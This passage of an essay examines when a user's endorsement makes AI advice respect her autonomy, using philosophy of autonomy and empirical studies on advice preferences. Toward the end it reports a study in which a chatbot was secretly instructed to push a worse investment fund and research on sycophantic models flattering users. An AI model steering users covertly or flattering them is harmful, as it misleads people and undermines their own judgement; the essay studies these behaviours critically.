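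Sometimes the nurse can tell that a recommendation is wrong without repeating the whole comparison. Raz pointed out that a mistake can be clear without being large. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, we can see the mistake without redoing the sum. In the same way, the nurse can reject a recommendation that puts her parents in the wrong city. The track-record argument is also weaker for jobs than for doses, because a choice of job has no agreed result to score, and she will never find out how the hospital job would have gone.

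Raz's account therefore requires, as Dworkin's does not, that the adviser deserve her trust. The adviser must work from her reasons, including how much she minds the drive, and handle them better than she would. Whether it does can vary by person and topic. Raz thought that an expert on drugs might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if other people were. A payroll clerk may have good reason to defer to an adviser about train times but none to defer to it about take-home pay.

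The service conception, in turn, lacks Dworkin's requirement that the user endorse the process. Raz gave consent only a secondary role, so an adviser could pass his test even if the user never wanted its guidance. If the adviser handles Martin's money better than he does, he has a reason to listen to it, but that doesn't make its choices his own. An adviser meant to respect autonomy and give good advice has to meet both standards, and evidence that it meets one isn't evidence that it meets the other.

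*The Death of the Legal Author* mentions Raz's further condition that people must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons again themselves. A balanced list of the two jobs' merits fails this condition because the nurse still has to do all the weighing. If she wants help with that, an adviser can provide it only by making a recommendation.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz also restricted authority to matters where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Choosing whom to marry plausibly falls outside that limit. A matchmaker with an excellent record might find a woman a better husband than she would have found herself, but something would be lost if she married him simply because the matchmaker said so.

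It is less clear who should decide which matters fall under the exception. If the nurse says she would rather have the right job than choose it herself, Dworkin's account gives an adviser no reason to argue. On Raz's account she could be mistaken, because the exception depends on what is better, not on what she prefers. An adviser that enforced the exception against her wishes would be applying a substantive account of how people should live. It can respect Raz's point more modestly by explaining its recommendation and inviting her to disagree. She would still have a judgement to make, as would the matchmaker's client if offered an opinion.

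### Deferring about right and wrong

The nurse might instead ask whether it would be wrong to take the hospital job and leave her brother to look after their parents alone. Philosophers distinguish personal autonomy, which applies to any part of a life, from moral autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains moral autonomy in Kant's sense as the capacity of rational agents to impose the moral law on themselves. This idea has encouraged the view that nobody can properly settle a moral question by taking someone else's word for it.

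In *Moral autonomy* (1981), later a chapter of his 1988 book, Dworkin set out to evaluate the view that a moral agent must be autonomous, which he observed is shared by philosophers as different as Kant, Nietzsche, Popper and Sartre. He began from the idea that a morally autonomous person's principles are her own and listed six things this might mean. She might be the author of her principles, choose them, or have her own will as their ultimate source. She might decide which principles to accept as binding, or take responsibility for the ones she applies. Or she might refuse to accept anyone else's moral judgement without considering the matter independently.

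Dworkin thought it implausible that people author their own morality. He argued that they no more invent it than they invent the language they speak. He also did not think people are generally required to refuse moral authorities, which is the point that matters most for advice. People have limited time and knowledge, and they can have good reasons to rely on others in moral matters, as they do elsewhere. This view is consistent with his position on the monk, who takes much of his morality from his order.

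Later critics of moral deference mostly focus on what the person who defers lacks, rather than on autonomy. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which requires grasping the reasons why it is wrong and being able to use them in new cases. Similarly, if the nurse learns only that leaving her brother would be wrong, she can't explain to him why, and she won't know whether it would still be wrong if he wanted to do the caring. Hills doesn't object to moral advice that people use to help them think.

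Sarah McGrath raised a related puzzle in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). If there are moral facts, relying on someone who knows them should be as unremarkable as relying on someone for ordinary facts, yet it seems odd. By "pure" she meant deference that isn't explained by the other person knowing more of the non-moral facts. The nurse could comfortably rely on the adviser about how many hours of care her parents will need, but it is stranger for her to know all that and still ask what she ought to do. McGrath has also pointed out that we have no independent check on moral reliability. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can judge someone's moral record only by using our own moral views.

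In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), Enoch considers someone who has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend's moral judgement on such matters is better than his own. If he relies on his own judgement, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and other people would suffer for the mistake. Enoch argues that he should defer, because insisting on working it out alone would put his own moral achievement ahead of other people's lives. Enoch grants that there is something uncomfortable about deferring, but he thinks the fault lies in whatever shortcoming makes it necessary. Someone with that shortcoming still does better to defer than to act on bad judgement.

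Enoch's argument is persuasive, but it assumes that we can know whose judgement is better, which is hard, as McGrath points out, though not always impossible. The nurse may know from experience that she finds excuses for herself when family duties become tiresome, and that she later agrees with people who told her so. That gives her a reason to listen to almost anyone without the same temptation, but less reason to trust this adviser in particular. She also has a week to decide and a brother she can telephone, so she can get much of the safety Enoch wants by asking for the adviser's reasons and testing them. The case for deference is stronger when a decision is urgent and mainly affects other people.

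### Artificial moral advisers

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed a system that would avoid much of this difficulty by taking its values from the user. If a user told it she cares about animal welfare, it would find a restaurant that buys meat only from farms that meet her standard. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant." People who can't state their principles could answer questions about cases, and the system would work out rules from their answers. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would respect users' autonomy and even enhance it, because people often fall short of their own standards through haste, bias or lack of information.

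Their design fits the transfer argument well. The user supplies the values, so she seems to defer only about facts and logic. It also fits Raz's dependence thesis, since the system works from commitments she already has. Giubilini and Savulescu also allow a looser arrangement. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what this requires could choose a version that Catholic experts had set up. Like the monk, she would have endorsed a tradition and left its application to others.

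However, principles rarely settle how they apply to a particular case. The nurse can say that she cares about her family and about fairness, but the adviser still has to decide whether her brother's tiredness counts as unfairness to him and how much a higher salary would make up for it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that the usual tests give a model a clear dilemma with the morally relevant features already identified, whereas a real adviser must first work out which features matter. It also reports that researchers had reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. An adviser whose recommendation depends on how the nurse words her question is not deriving it from her values.

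Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, objects that such systems contain ethical assumptions that developers and users may not notice, and cites evidence that more recent versions of ChatGPT give mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce. A user who asked for advice based on her own values and received utilitarian advice would have endorsed a process that the adviser was not using. Richter also contrasts moral advice with cancer detection, where developers can test a system for safety before anyone relies on it. We have no such benchmark for moral judgement, because people disagree about the right answers. This is McGrath's problem again, and it rules out the track-record argument in the cases where the nurse would most like to use it.

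In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead proposed a system that behaves more like Socrates. As Richter describes it, the system challenges the user's positions and helps her analyse arguments, but she makes the final decision. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars who want such advisers to facilitate moral reflection rather than act as authorities. This design answers Hills directly. If the adviser asks the nurse what she would think if her brother were the one with the job offer, she may come to understand why leaving him would or wouldn't be wrong.

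A purely Socratic adviser never gives an opinion, even to people who have asked for one and thought about why they want it. Giubilini and Savulescu expect their system to prompt reflection too, by giving counterintuitive answers that make users reconsider either their principles or their judgements about the case. The nurse might learn more from a frank "yes, I think it would be unfair to him" with reasons than from another question. For moral matters, a sensible default is to give the reasons first, then an opinion if she wants one, and to say which value judgements the opinion depends on. She can then disagree with a particular judgement instead of having to accept or reject the whole verdict.

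### Three ways the argument can fail

Some endorsements, such as "Just tell me what's best and I'll do it," are too general to cover any particular piece of advice. In *Paternalism* Dworkin considered citizens who consent to a system of government without consenting to each of its measures. He called this "a more-or-less blank check" and said it therefore needed carefully defined limits. An endorsement of an adviser is probably too general if the user could not have said, when she gave it, what sort of advice it excluded.

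The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with vague instructions by interpreting them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars on a retail platform. The agent must use discretion, and the law extends a human agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. This rule is reasonable for doing business but too broad as a measure of endorsement, because an act can be necessary to the user's objective and still horrify her. Her original instruction also gives less support to interpretations that would surprise her more.

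The extreme case of a general endorsement is a contract to become someone's slave. John Stuart Mill thought the law should not enforce such a contract, since the person gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Dworkin agreed, because refusing to enforce it preserves the person's freedom to make later choices. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, replies that Mill and Dworkin misidentify the wrong, because freedom matters as a means and is not a central value in itself. Dworkin could consistently hold that a slave can be autonomous, because the fact that a person identifies with obedience doesn't mean that anyone should hold him to it after he stops. Odysseus gets his liberty back once the ship has passed the Sirens. A user's promise to follow an adviser forever would have no such end, and the adviser should not treat it as binding.

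A user may also endorse a process she doesn't understand. This can't always undermine her autonomy, or nobody could autonomously follow a pharmacist's advice. The nurse doesn't need to know the chemistry because she knows that pharmacists train for years, that they work from tested doses and that somebody investigates their mistakes. An equivalent understanding of an AI adviser would cover whose values it uses, what it knows about her, who pays for it and where it tends to go wrong, but it wouldn't need to cover how the model computes its answers. Raz's account supports this, since he held that people must have a reliable means of telling who has legitimate authority over them.

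If she knows none of these things, she has endorsed only the source. She is then in the same position as Frankfurt's admirer, because nothing his hero did could count as a departure from what the admirer endorsed. An explanation from the adviser helps only if it matches how the adviser reached its advice, and she usually can't check that. For doses or train times, she can judge the adviser by its results instead. For the question about her brother, she has no agreed record of results and often can't see the process clearly either, so the argument from endorsement is weakest there.

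Finally, the process may change after she has endorsed it. A company can replace the model behind an adviser overnight while keeping the name and voice, and the new model may give different advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. A user who had come to trust one model's advice about what relatives owe each other could end up following another's without knowing it.

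Not every change cancels an endorsement. A monk's vow still holds when his monastery elects a new abbot, because the new abbot must follow the same Rule. If the nurse endorsed an adviser that compares options by her stated priorities and admits its mistakes, her endorsement still holds after a correction to how it calculates tax. A new tendency to favour careers over family would cancel her endorsement, even if the new version gives better advice by Raz's standard, because she hasn't agreed to that improvement. The adviser should tell her about such changes and ask whether she still wants its recommendations.

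Gradual changes in a user's values are harder to notice. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that their adviser might develop a user's moral code over time, and that ideally it would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". Suppose the nurse first told it that family comes first, but after two years of its suggestions she ranks family below her career. She may now sincerely approve of how it advises her. But if it helped change the values by which she judges it, her approval is partly a result of its influence. She can compare her earlier and current rankings only if she remembers, or can look up, what she first told it.

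## Finding out what users endorse

An adviser can apply the test only if it knows what the user endorses, and most users have never said. A developer might therefore look to studies of what people in general want from an adviser, but the findings appear to conflict on whether people want recommendations at all.

### Do people want recommendations?

Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, compared four designs for an adviser, using one scenario about health and one about finance. In complete agency, the adviser only gives information, and in guided agency it also makes a recommendation. The other two designs, outcome efficacy and outcome expectancy, prioritize good results. Their names seem to reflect a distinction from *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020), an experiment in which 1,589 people in the United States chose between goal-directed and adoption-directed advice.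 A doctor gives goal-directed advice if she recommends the hour of daily exercise that would do a patient the most good, and adoption-directed advice if she recommends a short walk he is more likely to take.

Participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred only information from an AI adviser, but information and a recommendation from a human expert. Wiesenfeld and Nov suggest that people assign different normative roles to AI advisers and human experts. If we went by these preferences alone, an AI adviser would normally withhold its recommendation from the nurse.

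*Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 people, which found that people think less of human advisers who leave the choice to them without recommending an option. In the first, 196 people in Chicago's parks imagined a hard choice between two medical procedures. The doctor told all of them that both procedures had risks and that either could turn out well. She then recommended one procedure to some participants and told the others that the choice was theirs. The researchers called the recommendation paternalism, but the patient still decides, so it is much the same as guided agency.

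On a seven-point scale, participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68) than the doctor who left the choice to them. Both gaps are modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Participants were also more willing to return to the doctor who made a recommendation, and they thought her just as ethical as the other. In a second experiment, with 451 people, the researchers added a choice of retirement plan and a decision about a presentation at work. The overall gap in helpfulness grew to a full point, though in the workplace scenario people thought the two advisers equally competent.

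The next three experiments, each with about 800 people, tested other explanations. When participants compared two doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation. They also preferred a recommendation when the patient in the scenario hadn't asked for one. In the fifth experiment, some advisers went through similar past cases and helped the person reach a decision, roughly as a Socratic adviser would. That halved the gap in helpfulness.

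The sixth experiment used real raffles with small prizes, and the overall preference for recommendations disappeared. People who found the choice difficult still favored the adviser who recommended, while those who found it easy had no such preference and sometimes favored the adviser who left the decision to them. Ratings of the recommending adviser hardly changed with difficulty, but ratings of the other adviser fell as difficulty rose. Kassirer and colleagues conclude that leaving the decision to the advisee may be the riskier approach when the adviser doesn't know how strong the advisee's preferences are. Doctors don't seem to expect this, since the 127 physicians in a pilot study were split about evenly over which approach patients would prefer.

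These ratings don't show that the recommendations were good. In the first and last experiments, the researchers picked the recommended option at random, so participants were responding to having a recommendation at all. In the first five, participants knew the adviser only from a short description, and the researchers had written the decisions to be hard.

### Why both results can be right

Wiesenfeld and Nov's participants also wanted recommendations from human experts. The two papers differ on whether people want the same from AI, and people may have several reasons for wanting less from it.

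One reason users may want an AI adviser to withhold its recommendation is that they doubt its judgement. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions. They thought expert advice fitted the person's situation better, by 0.39 of a standard deviation, and was less likely to mislead someone who knew little about money, by 0.30. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser when the human and the AI were equally competent. They preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent, or when getting help meant admitting something embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports that the preference for human experts appeared stronger in health than in finance.

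When the nurse says "just give me the facts", she may doubt that the adviser's opinion is worth having, or she may want to choose her job without anyone's opinion. If she only doubts its judgement, a good record could change her mind, and an adviser that still withheld its recommendation would then be acting on a preference she no longer had. If she wants to choose on her own, a good record gives the adviser no reason to offer its opinion.

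Her preference could also change merely because the AI seems more human. *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a reader's commentary, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on research that found that people were more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but that the difference nearly vanished when the AI seemed human. A warmer voice could therefore make users more willing to take recommendations without making the recommendations better.

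The studies also put people in different positions. Choosing among designs is a calm, general exercise, whereas Kassirer and colleagues asked people to imagine being stuck. Someone could sincerely choose an information-only adviser in a survey and feel abandoned by it a month later when choosing between two contracts. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a related pattern across earlier studies, in which people prefer human advice when they have a decision to make but not when they judge the advice as bystanders.

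### Giving up control

Neither paper shows when people would let an adviser decide for them. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) studied this in three experiments in *Beyond algorithm aversion*. They report 841 participants in total, though the samples they describe add up to 631. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each either recommended an action and waited for approval or acted automatically, and promised either a high or a low benefit.

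In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. They cared far more about the return than about control. The algorithm's return explained about 26% of the variation in their preferences and the human's return about 20%, while control explained 1% to 2%. In the second, 210 people had a real £1 to invest, and control made no detectable difference. In the third, another 210 people imagined using a dating service that was either 75% or 95% accurate. Control explained 13% to 15% of the variation, more than accuracy did.

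The second result is weak evidence about larger decisions, because nobody loses much by giving up control of £1. The contrast between investing and dating is more informative. Some of the drop in the importance of benefits may come from the figures the researchers chose, since 3% and 21% are further apart in practice than 75% and 95% accuracy. But control also became much more important in its own right, even though it meant the same thing in both experiments. People seem readier to give up a decision when success has an agreed measure, such as profit. The nurse's choice of job is partly about pay, but otherwise it is more like choosing whom to date.

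*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* looked at a wider range of roles. The researchers measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and showed each person three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended what the person's values favored, for reasons drawn from those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite choice. For example, it told someone who put friendship above achievement to skip a friend's party and prepare for work, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

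When asked whom they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time and the other two 31% and 29% of the time. This suggests that people can want a way of reasoning without wanting it to confirm what they already think, which is how endorsing a process differs from agreeing with a piece of advice. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred each person's favored decision from a questionnaire.

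The preference faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, and no adviser was consistently the favorite. Participants also wanted no adviser at all more often, opting out of 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about who could act for them. Those with stronger values were more likely to opt out. For drafting, the third of participants with the strongest values opted out 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

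The choices were hypothetical, and participants picked advisers for the new tasks without seeing their advice. The drafting tasks also involved different situations. But the questions about consulting and acting used the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% is good evidence that many people who would take an AI's advice on a matter would not let it act.

### Saying, choosing and endorsing

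Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which we infer from their choices. Wiesenfeld and Nov ask which kind of preference AI systems should follow, since many people who say they want to keep control also use systems that decide for them. On Dworkin's account, neither kind is enough to show what a person endorses, because endorsement is her attitude to what moves her to act.

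Frankfurt's three addicts all take the drug, whatever they think of the craving, so their revealed preferences don't show whether they endorse it. Martin's record would also look the same if he wished he relied on the adviser less. A developer who counted visits as endorsement would be most confident about the users with the strongest habits, including those who would like to break them.

Stated preferences have a different weakness because people often give them quickly and without a specific situation in mind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 people's instructions for how an AI should behave, written for a survey that covered 75 countries. The instructions averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The paper describes the answers as "top of mind" preferences. Almost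 half the respondents asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. If the nurse told her adviser to be honest, that instruction wouldn't show whether she wanted its opinion of her job offers.

People can also be wrong about why they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of situations and asked in which one they would rather have AI draft an email. Across 750 choices, people mainly wanted help with emails that took effort to write, and urgency made no difference. Yet when asked what had mattered, they ranked urgency first. A rule based on their stated reasons predicted 57.7% of their choices, less than a rule that weighted every factor equally (58.9%) or one based on their past choices (61.3%).

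These differences are small, and the choices were themselves hypothetical. Lai and colleagues conclude that writing tools should learn from what users do instead of asking them. That may be sensible for a tool that has to guess when to offer a draft, but it doesn't show what users endorse. An adviser could predict perfectly which recommendations Martin will accept and still not know whether he is glad to be someone who accepts them.

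People's approval of a source also doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, participants judged whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won at home, with advice from computer systems. An algorithm, an expert or both had selected the inputs to each system. Participants liked the combination best overall, but the selection method made no significant difference to how much they relied on the advice, even when they had chosen the method themselves. Their stated approval of a method therefore wasn't good evidence that they followed the advice because of that method, which is what the argument from endorsement requires.

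Surveys can still give an adviser a starting point with a new user. They can support a guess about what she would accept on reflection, which may be enough for informing her or recommending an option, but not for deciding for her. The guess should be tentative, because even among Kassirer and colleagues' participants who compared two doctors directly, about a third chose the one who made no recommendation, and the majority can't endorse anything on their behalf. If a new user seems torn, the adviser could let her choose between a comparison and an opinion.

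### How to ask

An adviser can get closer to finding out whether a user endorses its influence by describing how she has been using it and asking whether she wants to carry on. It might tell Martin that he has brought it forty decisions in three months, that he followed its suggestion in thirty-six, and that two of those turned out badly. Then it could ask whether he is happy with that. His answer would give his own view of an influence he can now see, which neither his record nor a general survey can provide.

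A good time to ask the nurse what she endorses is a few days after a real piece of advice, when she remembers how it helped and has nothing urgent to decide. When she first opens the adviser, she knows too little about it to endorse anything. In the middle of a hard decision, she may want a recommendation mainly to end the difficulty. The adviser can reasonably give it, but shouldn't treat her request as a standing instruction.

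If the adviser waits much longer, it should show her the earlier conversation. Lai and colleagues' participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the explanations they gave while choosing, but in 66% of those they gave afterwards. The later explanations listed more reasons in general, which accounts for part of the rise, but people also seem to revise their motives in hindsight.

There is a case for asking again much later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports the way things went, judging by her later preferences. Her answer depends on when she is asked. The nurse might be glad of the adviser's bluntness after a month at the clinic but regret it after two years. The paper mentions assessing endorsement over a period instead, which seems better suited to an adviser she keeps using.

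By then, though, she may be judging the clinic instead of the advice. The adviser could ask whether she would want the same kind of help again if the job had turned out badly. People may be able to judge advice separately from how things turned out. In the raffle experiment, learning whether they had won or lost didn't change how participants compared the two kinds of adviser, though they had little at stake.

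The adviser should ask separately about recommending, drafting and acting, and should ask about specific examples instead of broad headings such as "money" and "family". The nurse might want a recommendation on pay and pensions whenever they come up, one about her parents only if she asks, and nothing sent in her name without her approval. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, so a single on/off setting for recommendations would miss part of what she wants.

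The adviser should word its question so that the user sees what she would give up either way. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people expressed more stable preferences after thinking about trade-offs or other points of view. "Would you like recommendations?" makes recommendations sound as if they have no downside. The adviser could instead explain that an opinion may save her time but sway her towards one option, while a comparison leaves her to weigh the options herself. If she wants only facts, it can ask whether she doubts its judgement or would rather not hear anyone's.

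The company behind the adviser may have a stake in her answer. Kassirer and colleagues found that people facing hard decisions were more willing to return to an adviser who made a recommendation, so a company that wants frequent visits has a reason to encourage her to say yes. The company should make both answers equally easy to give, and it shouldn't repeat the question just because she said no.

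**How often to ask again.** If the adviser asked before every answer, users would soon agree without thinking. It makes more sense to ask when something changes, such as the model behind the adviser, the powers it requests or the kind of question the user brings. An occasional review is also worthwhile, because a habit like Martin's can grow without any such change. Once or twice a year might be enough for recommendations. Permission to act should expire sooner. For example, the nurse could give the adviser access to her email for the length of her job search and renew it if she wants to.

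Users can change their minds between reviews. If the nurse withdraws permission to act, the adviser should stop at once, whatever she said last month. If she snaps "don't tell me what to do" after a bad shift, it should withhold its recommendations that evening and ask later whether she meant it as a general rule. Some users won't want to discuss this, and the adviser shouldn't press them. It can keep responding to their requests, but it has no permission to decide for them.

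## Checking that the endorsement is the user's own

Suppose the nurse has told the adviser that she wants recommendations about pay and a frank opinion about her parents. Her answer counts for little if the adviser talked her into it. Dworkin's full formula therefore requires procedural independence, but philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether any such requirement can work.

### A regress or a loophole

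On Dworkin's account, the nurse's willingness to follow the adviser is her own because she endorses it. But her endorsement is also an attitude that something may have produced in her. If it must be autonomous too, she needs a further attitude endorsing it, formed just as independently, and then another endorsing that one. As Christman reports, Irving Thalberg argued in 1978 that requiring procedural independence therefore leads to an infinite regress. No one would then be autonomous, because no one has infinitely many attitudes.

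The alternative is to accept some endorsement without requiring a further one to support it. A manipulator can then defeat the test by shaping that endorsement. Christman describes a woman raised to believe that her calling was to be a subservient housewife. She wants that life and approves of wanting it, so she passes any test that requires only that her desires be consistent with each other.

In 1986 the philosopher Marilyn Friedman added a variation in which a woman hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them because other people conditioned her to believe she should. Her resentment seems to express who she is better than her principles do. An adviser should therefore take a user's grumbling seriously even when, on reflection, she approves of its advice. If the nurse says she is glad of the advice but keeps putting off reading it, her reluctance may be better evidence of her own view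 than what she says.

### Three replies

Frankfurt replied that a person can stop at a decisive commitment. In 1987 he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice and got the same answer can reasonably stop, because he is confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, an endorsement is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind.

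This explains why stopping need not be arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Christman imagines a hypnotist who plants a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after the victim learns about the hypnosis. The victim has no reservations about the desire. Frankfurt could require the person's confidence to be reasonable, but that would make rationality a further condition of autonomy. A user's certainty is also poor evidence for an adviser, because a user it has flattered for a year may have fewer doubts than one who has kept track of its mistakes.

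In his 1991 paper on autonomy and personal history, Christman proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. It is hers if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her reflection must have been uninhibited, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. To apply this test, we could tell the flattered user that the adviser praised her whenever she followed a suggestion and never mentioned its own errors. If she would have objected to this at the time, her approval isn't her own.

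One difficulty is that people can resent how they came to want something and still rightly think of it as theirs. A pianist whose parents bullied her into practising may hate what they did and love playing. Christman's later version, which asks whether she feels alienated from the desire once she has considered its history, handles her case better. A deeper difficulty is that people judge their history by standards that came from it, so the housewife may review her upbringing and find nothing to object to. The clause about inhibited reflection is meant to cover her case, but applying it requires knowing which influences inhibit reflection, and Dworkin left that task unfinished.

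Alfred Mele's reply, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), depends less on the person's opinion of her past. He describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works tirelessly because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too, until her dean secretly hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women then want the same things and endorse them equally. Mele thinks Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she can't in practice give up.

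This does not lead to a regress, because whether someone bypassed Beth's capacities is a fact about her past and doesn't depend on her approval. But an adviser rarely bypasses anyone's judgement. It is more likely to give the nurse bad information, and she can usually shed the opinion she forms from it. Mele covers some of these cases with a separate requirement that a person's beliefs allow informed deliberation. His example is a king whose staff steer his decisions by controlling what he hears about his kingdom. The king deliberates well, as the nurse might with an adviser that leaves out half of what she needs to know.

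The replies are more useful together, because Mele's concerns what the adviser did, Christman's what the user would think of it if she knew, and Frankfurt's when she can stop questioning her endorsement. *Disputing Autonomy* objects that theories of this kind treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a practical status that people claim, dispute and settle. This suggests that an adviser can treat a user's endorsement as sound until somebody has a specific reason to doubt it, such as evidence that the adviser concealed something. Nobody then has to confirm each endorsement with a further one, but somebody must be able to raise the doubt.

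### When the adviser produces the approval

An AI adviser can shape the nurse's opinion of it, ask for that opinion, and then rely on her answer when it recommends a job or writes to an employer for her. A hypnotist also influences his subject, but he doesn't usually ask her the next day whether she is satisfied and cite her answer as permission to continue. The adviser can do this without anyone intending it. If a company trains a model on users' ratings, behavior that wins good ratings, including flattery, may become more common.

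An adviser can legitimately influence the user's opinion of it, for example by explaining its mistakes. The table pairs some influences that break procedural independence with similar ones that improve reflection.

| Influence | How it can subvert reflection | What would improve reflection instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praising the nurse whenever she follows a suggestion | Telling her which parts of her reasoning were sound and which were not |
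| Concealed incentives | Recommending the clinic because it pays for referrals | Naming the payment and comparing the jobs by her own priorities |
| Framing | Always opening with the figure that favours one job | Showing how the comparison looks from either starting point |
| Exploited distress | Asking Martin for permission to manage his money while he is upset about his son | Helping with tonight's problem and leaving permissions until he is calmer |
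| Selective memory | Reminding the nurse only of advice that turned out well | Listing the failures too |

One way to tell these influences apart is to ask whether they would still work if the user understood them. A sound argument can still persuade her once she sees how it works, but selective memory depends on her not knowing what the adviser left out. The test is incomplete because some people respond to flattery even when they recognise it, and the student who asked for exaggerated praise did so knowingly.

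Another check is whether the influence works better when the advice is right. It should be easier to give the nurse a convincing comparison for the better job than for the worse one, but praise works equally well for either. If an adviser can lead people to a bad option as easily as to a good one, it isn't helping them see the difference.

### Pushing the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this in an experiment at the University of Bayreuth. Participants decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Whatever the index did, the first fund paid more to someone investing 50 units at a time, and the second paid more to someone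 investing 100, so each person had a right answer that wasn't obvious.

Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better of two funds. Another 600 first consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. The share choosing the better fund was 87.2% when the chatbot promoted it and 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to, so a misunderstanding of the fees doesn't explain its bad advice.

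Investors followed the chatbot more often when it promoted the better fund (87.2%) than when it promoted the worse one (65.6%). But nearly two-thirds is a large share for advice with no honest argument behind it. Financial sense gave limited protection. Among people who had chosen to invest larger amounts, 87.7% picked the better fund unaided, but fewer than half did after a chatbot promoted the worse one.

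In another version, the researchers told investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that a participant representing the bank would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. This made no detectable difference, and 35.2% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. But the disclosure was vague, because investors didn't know which choice earned the bonus. The result suggests that telling the nurse "we may receive payments from employers" would do little to protect her. A plain statement such as "the clinic pays us if you take this job" might still work, since the experiment didn't test one.

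Human advisers with a financial stake were less effective than the chatbots at steering investors to the worse fund. When lay advisers promoted that fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 38.4% when professional financial advisers promoted it. The professionals' result comes from a small group and doesn't differ significantly from the chatbots'. The problem therefore isn't unique to AI, though a chatbot can talk to far more people at once.

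Investors who dealt with the neutrally presented chatbot rated their satisfaction at 4.08 out of 5 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. They seem to have sensed something, but 3.75 still leans towards satisfied. A company could notice such a gap by averaging the ratings of hundreds of users, but one investor couldn't tell from her own satisfaction that she had chosen badly. The study involved small payments and usually a single exchange of messages, so it shows how easily advice can steer people but not how they come to endorse an adviser over months.

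### Flattery and feeling understood

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

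The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title included three experiments with 2,405 people.

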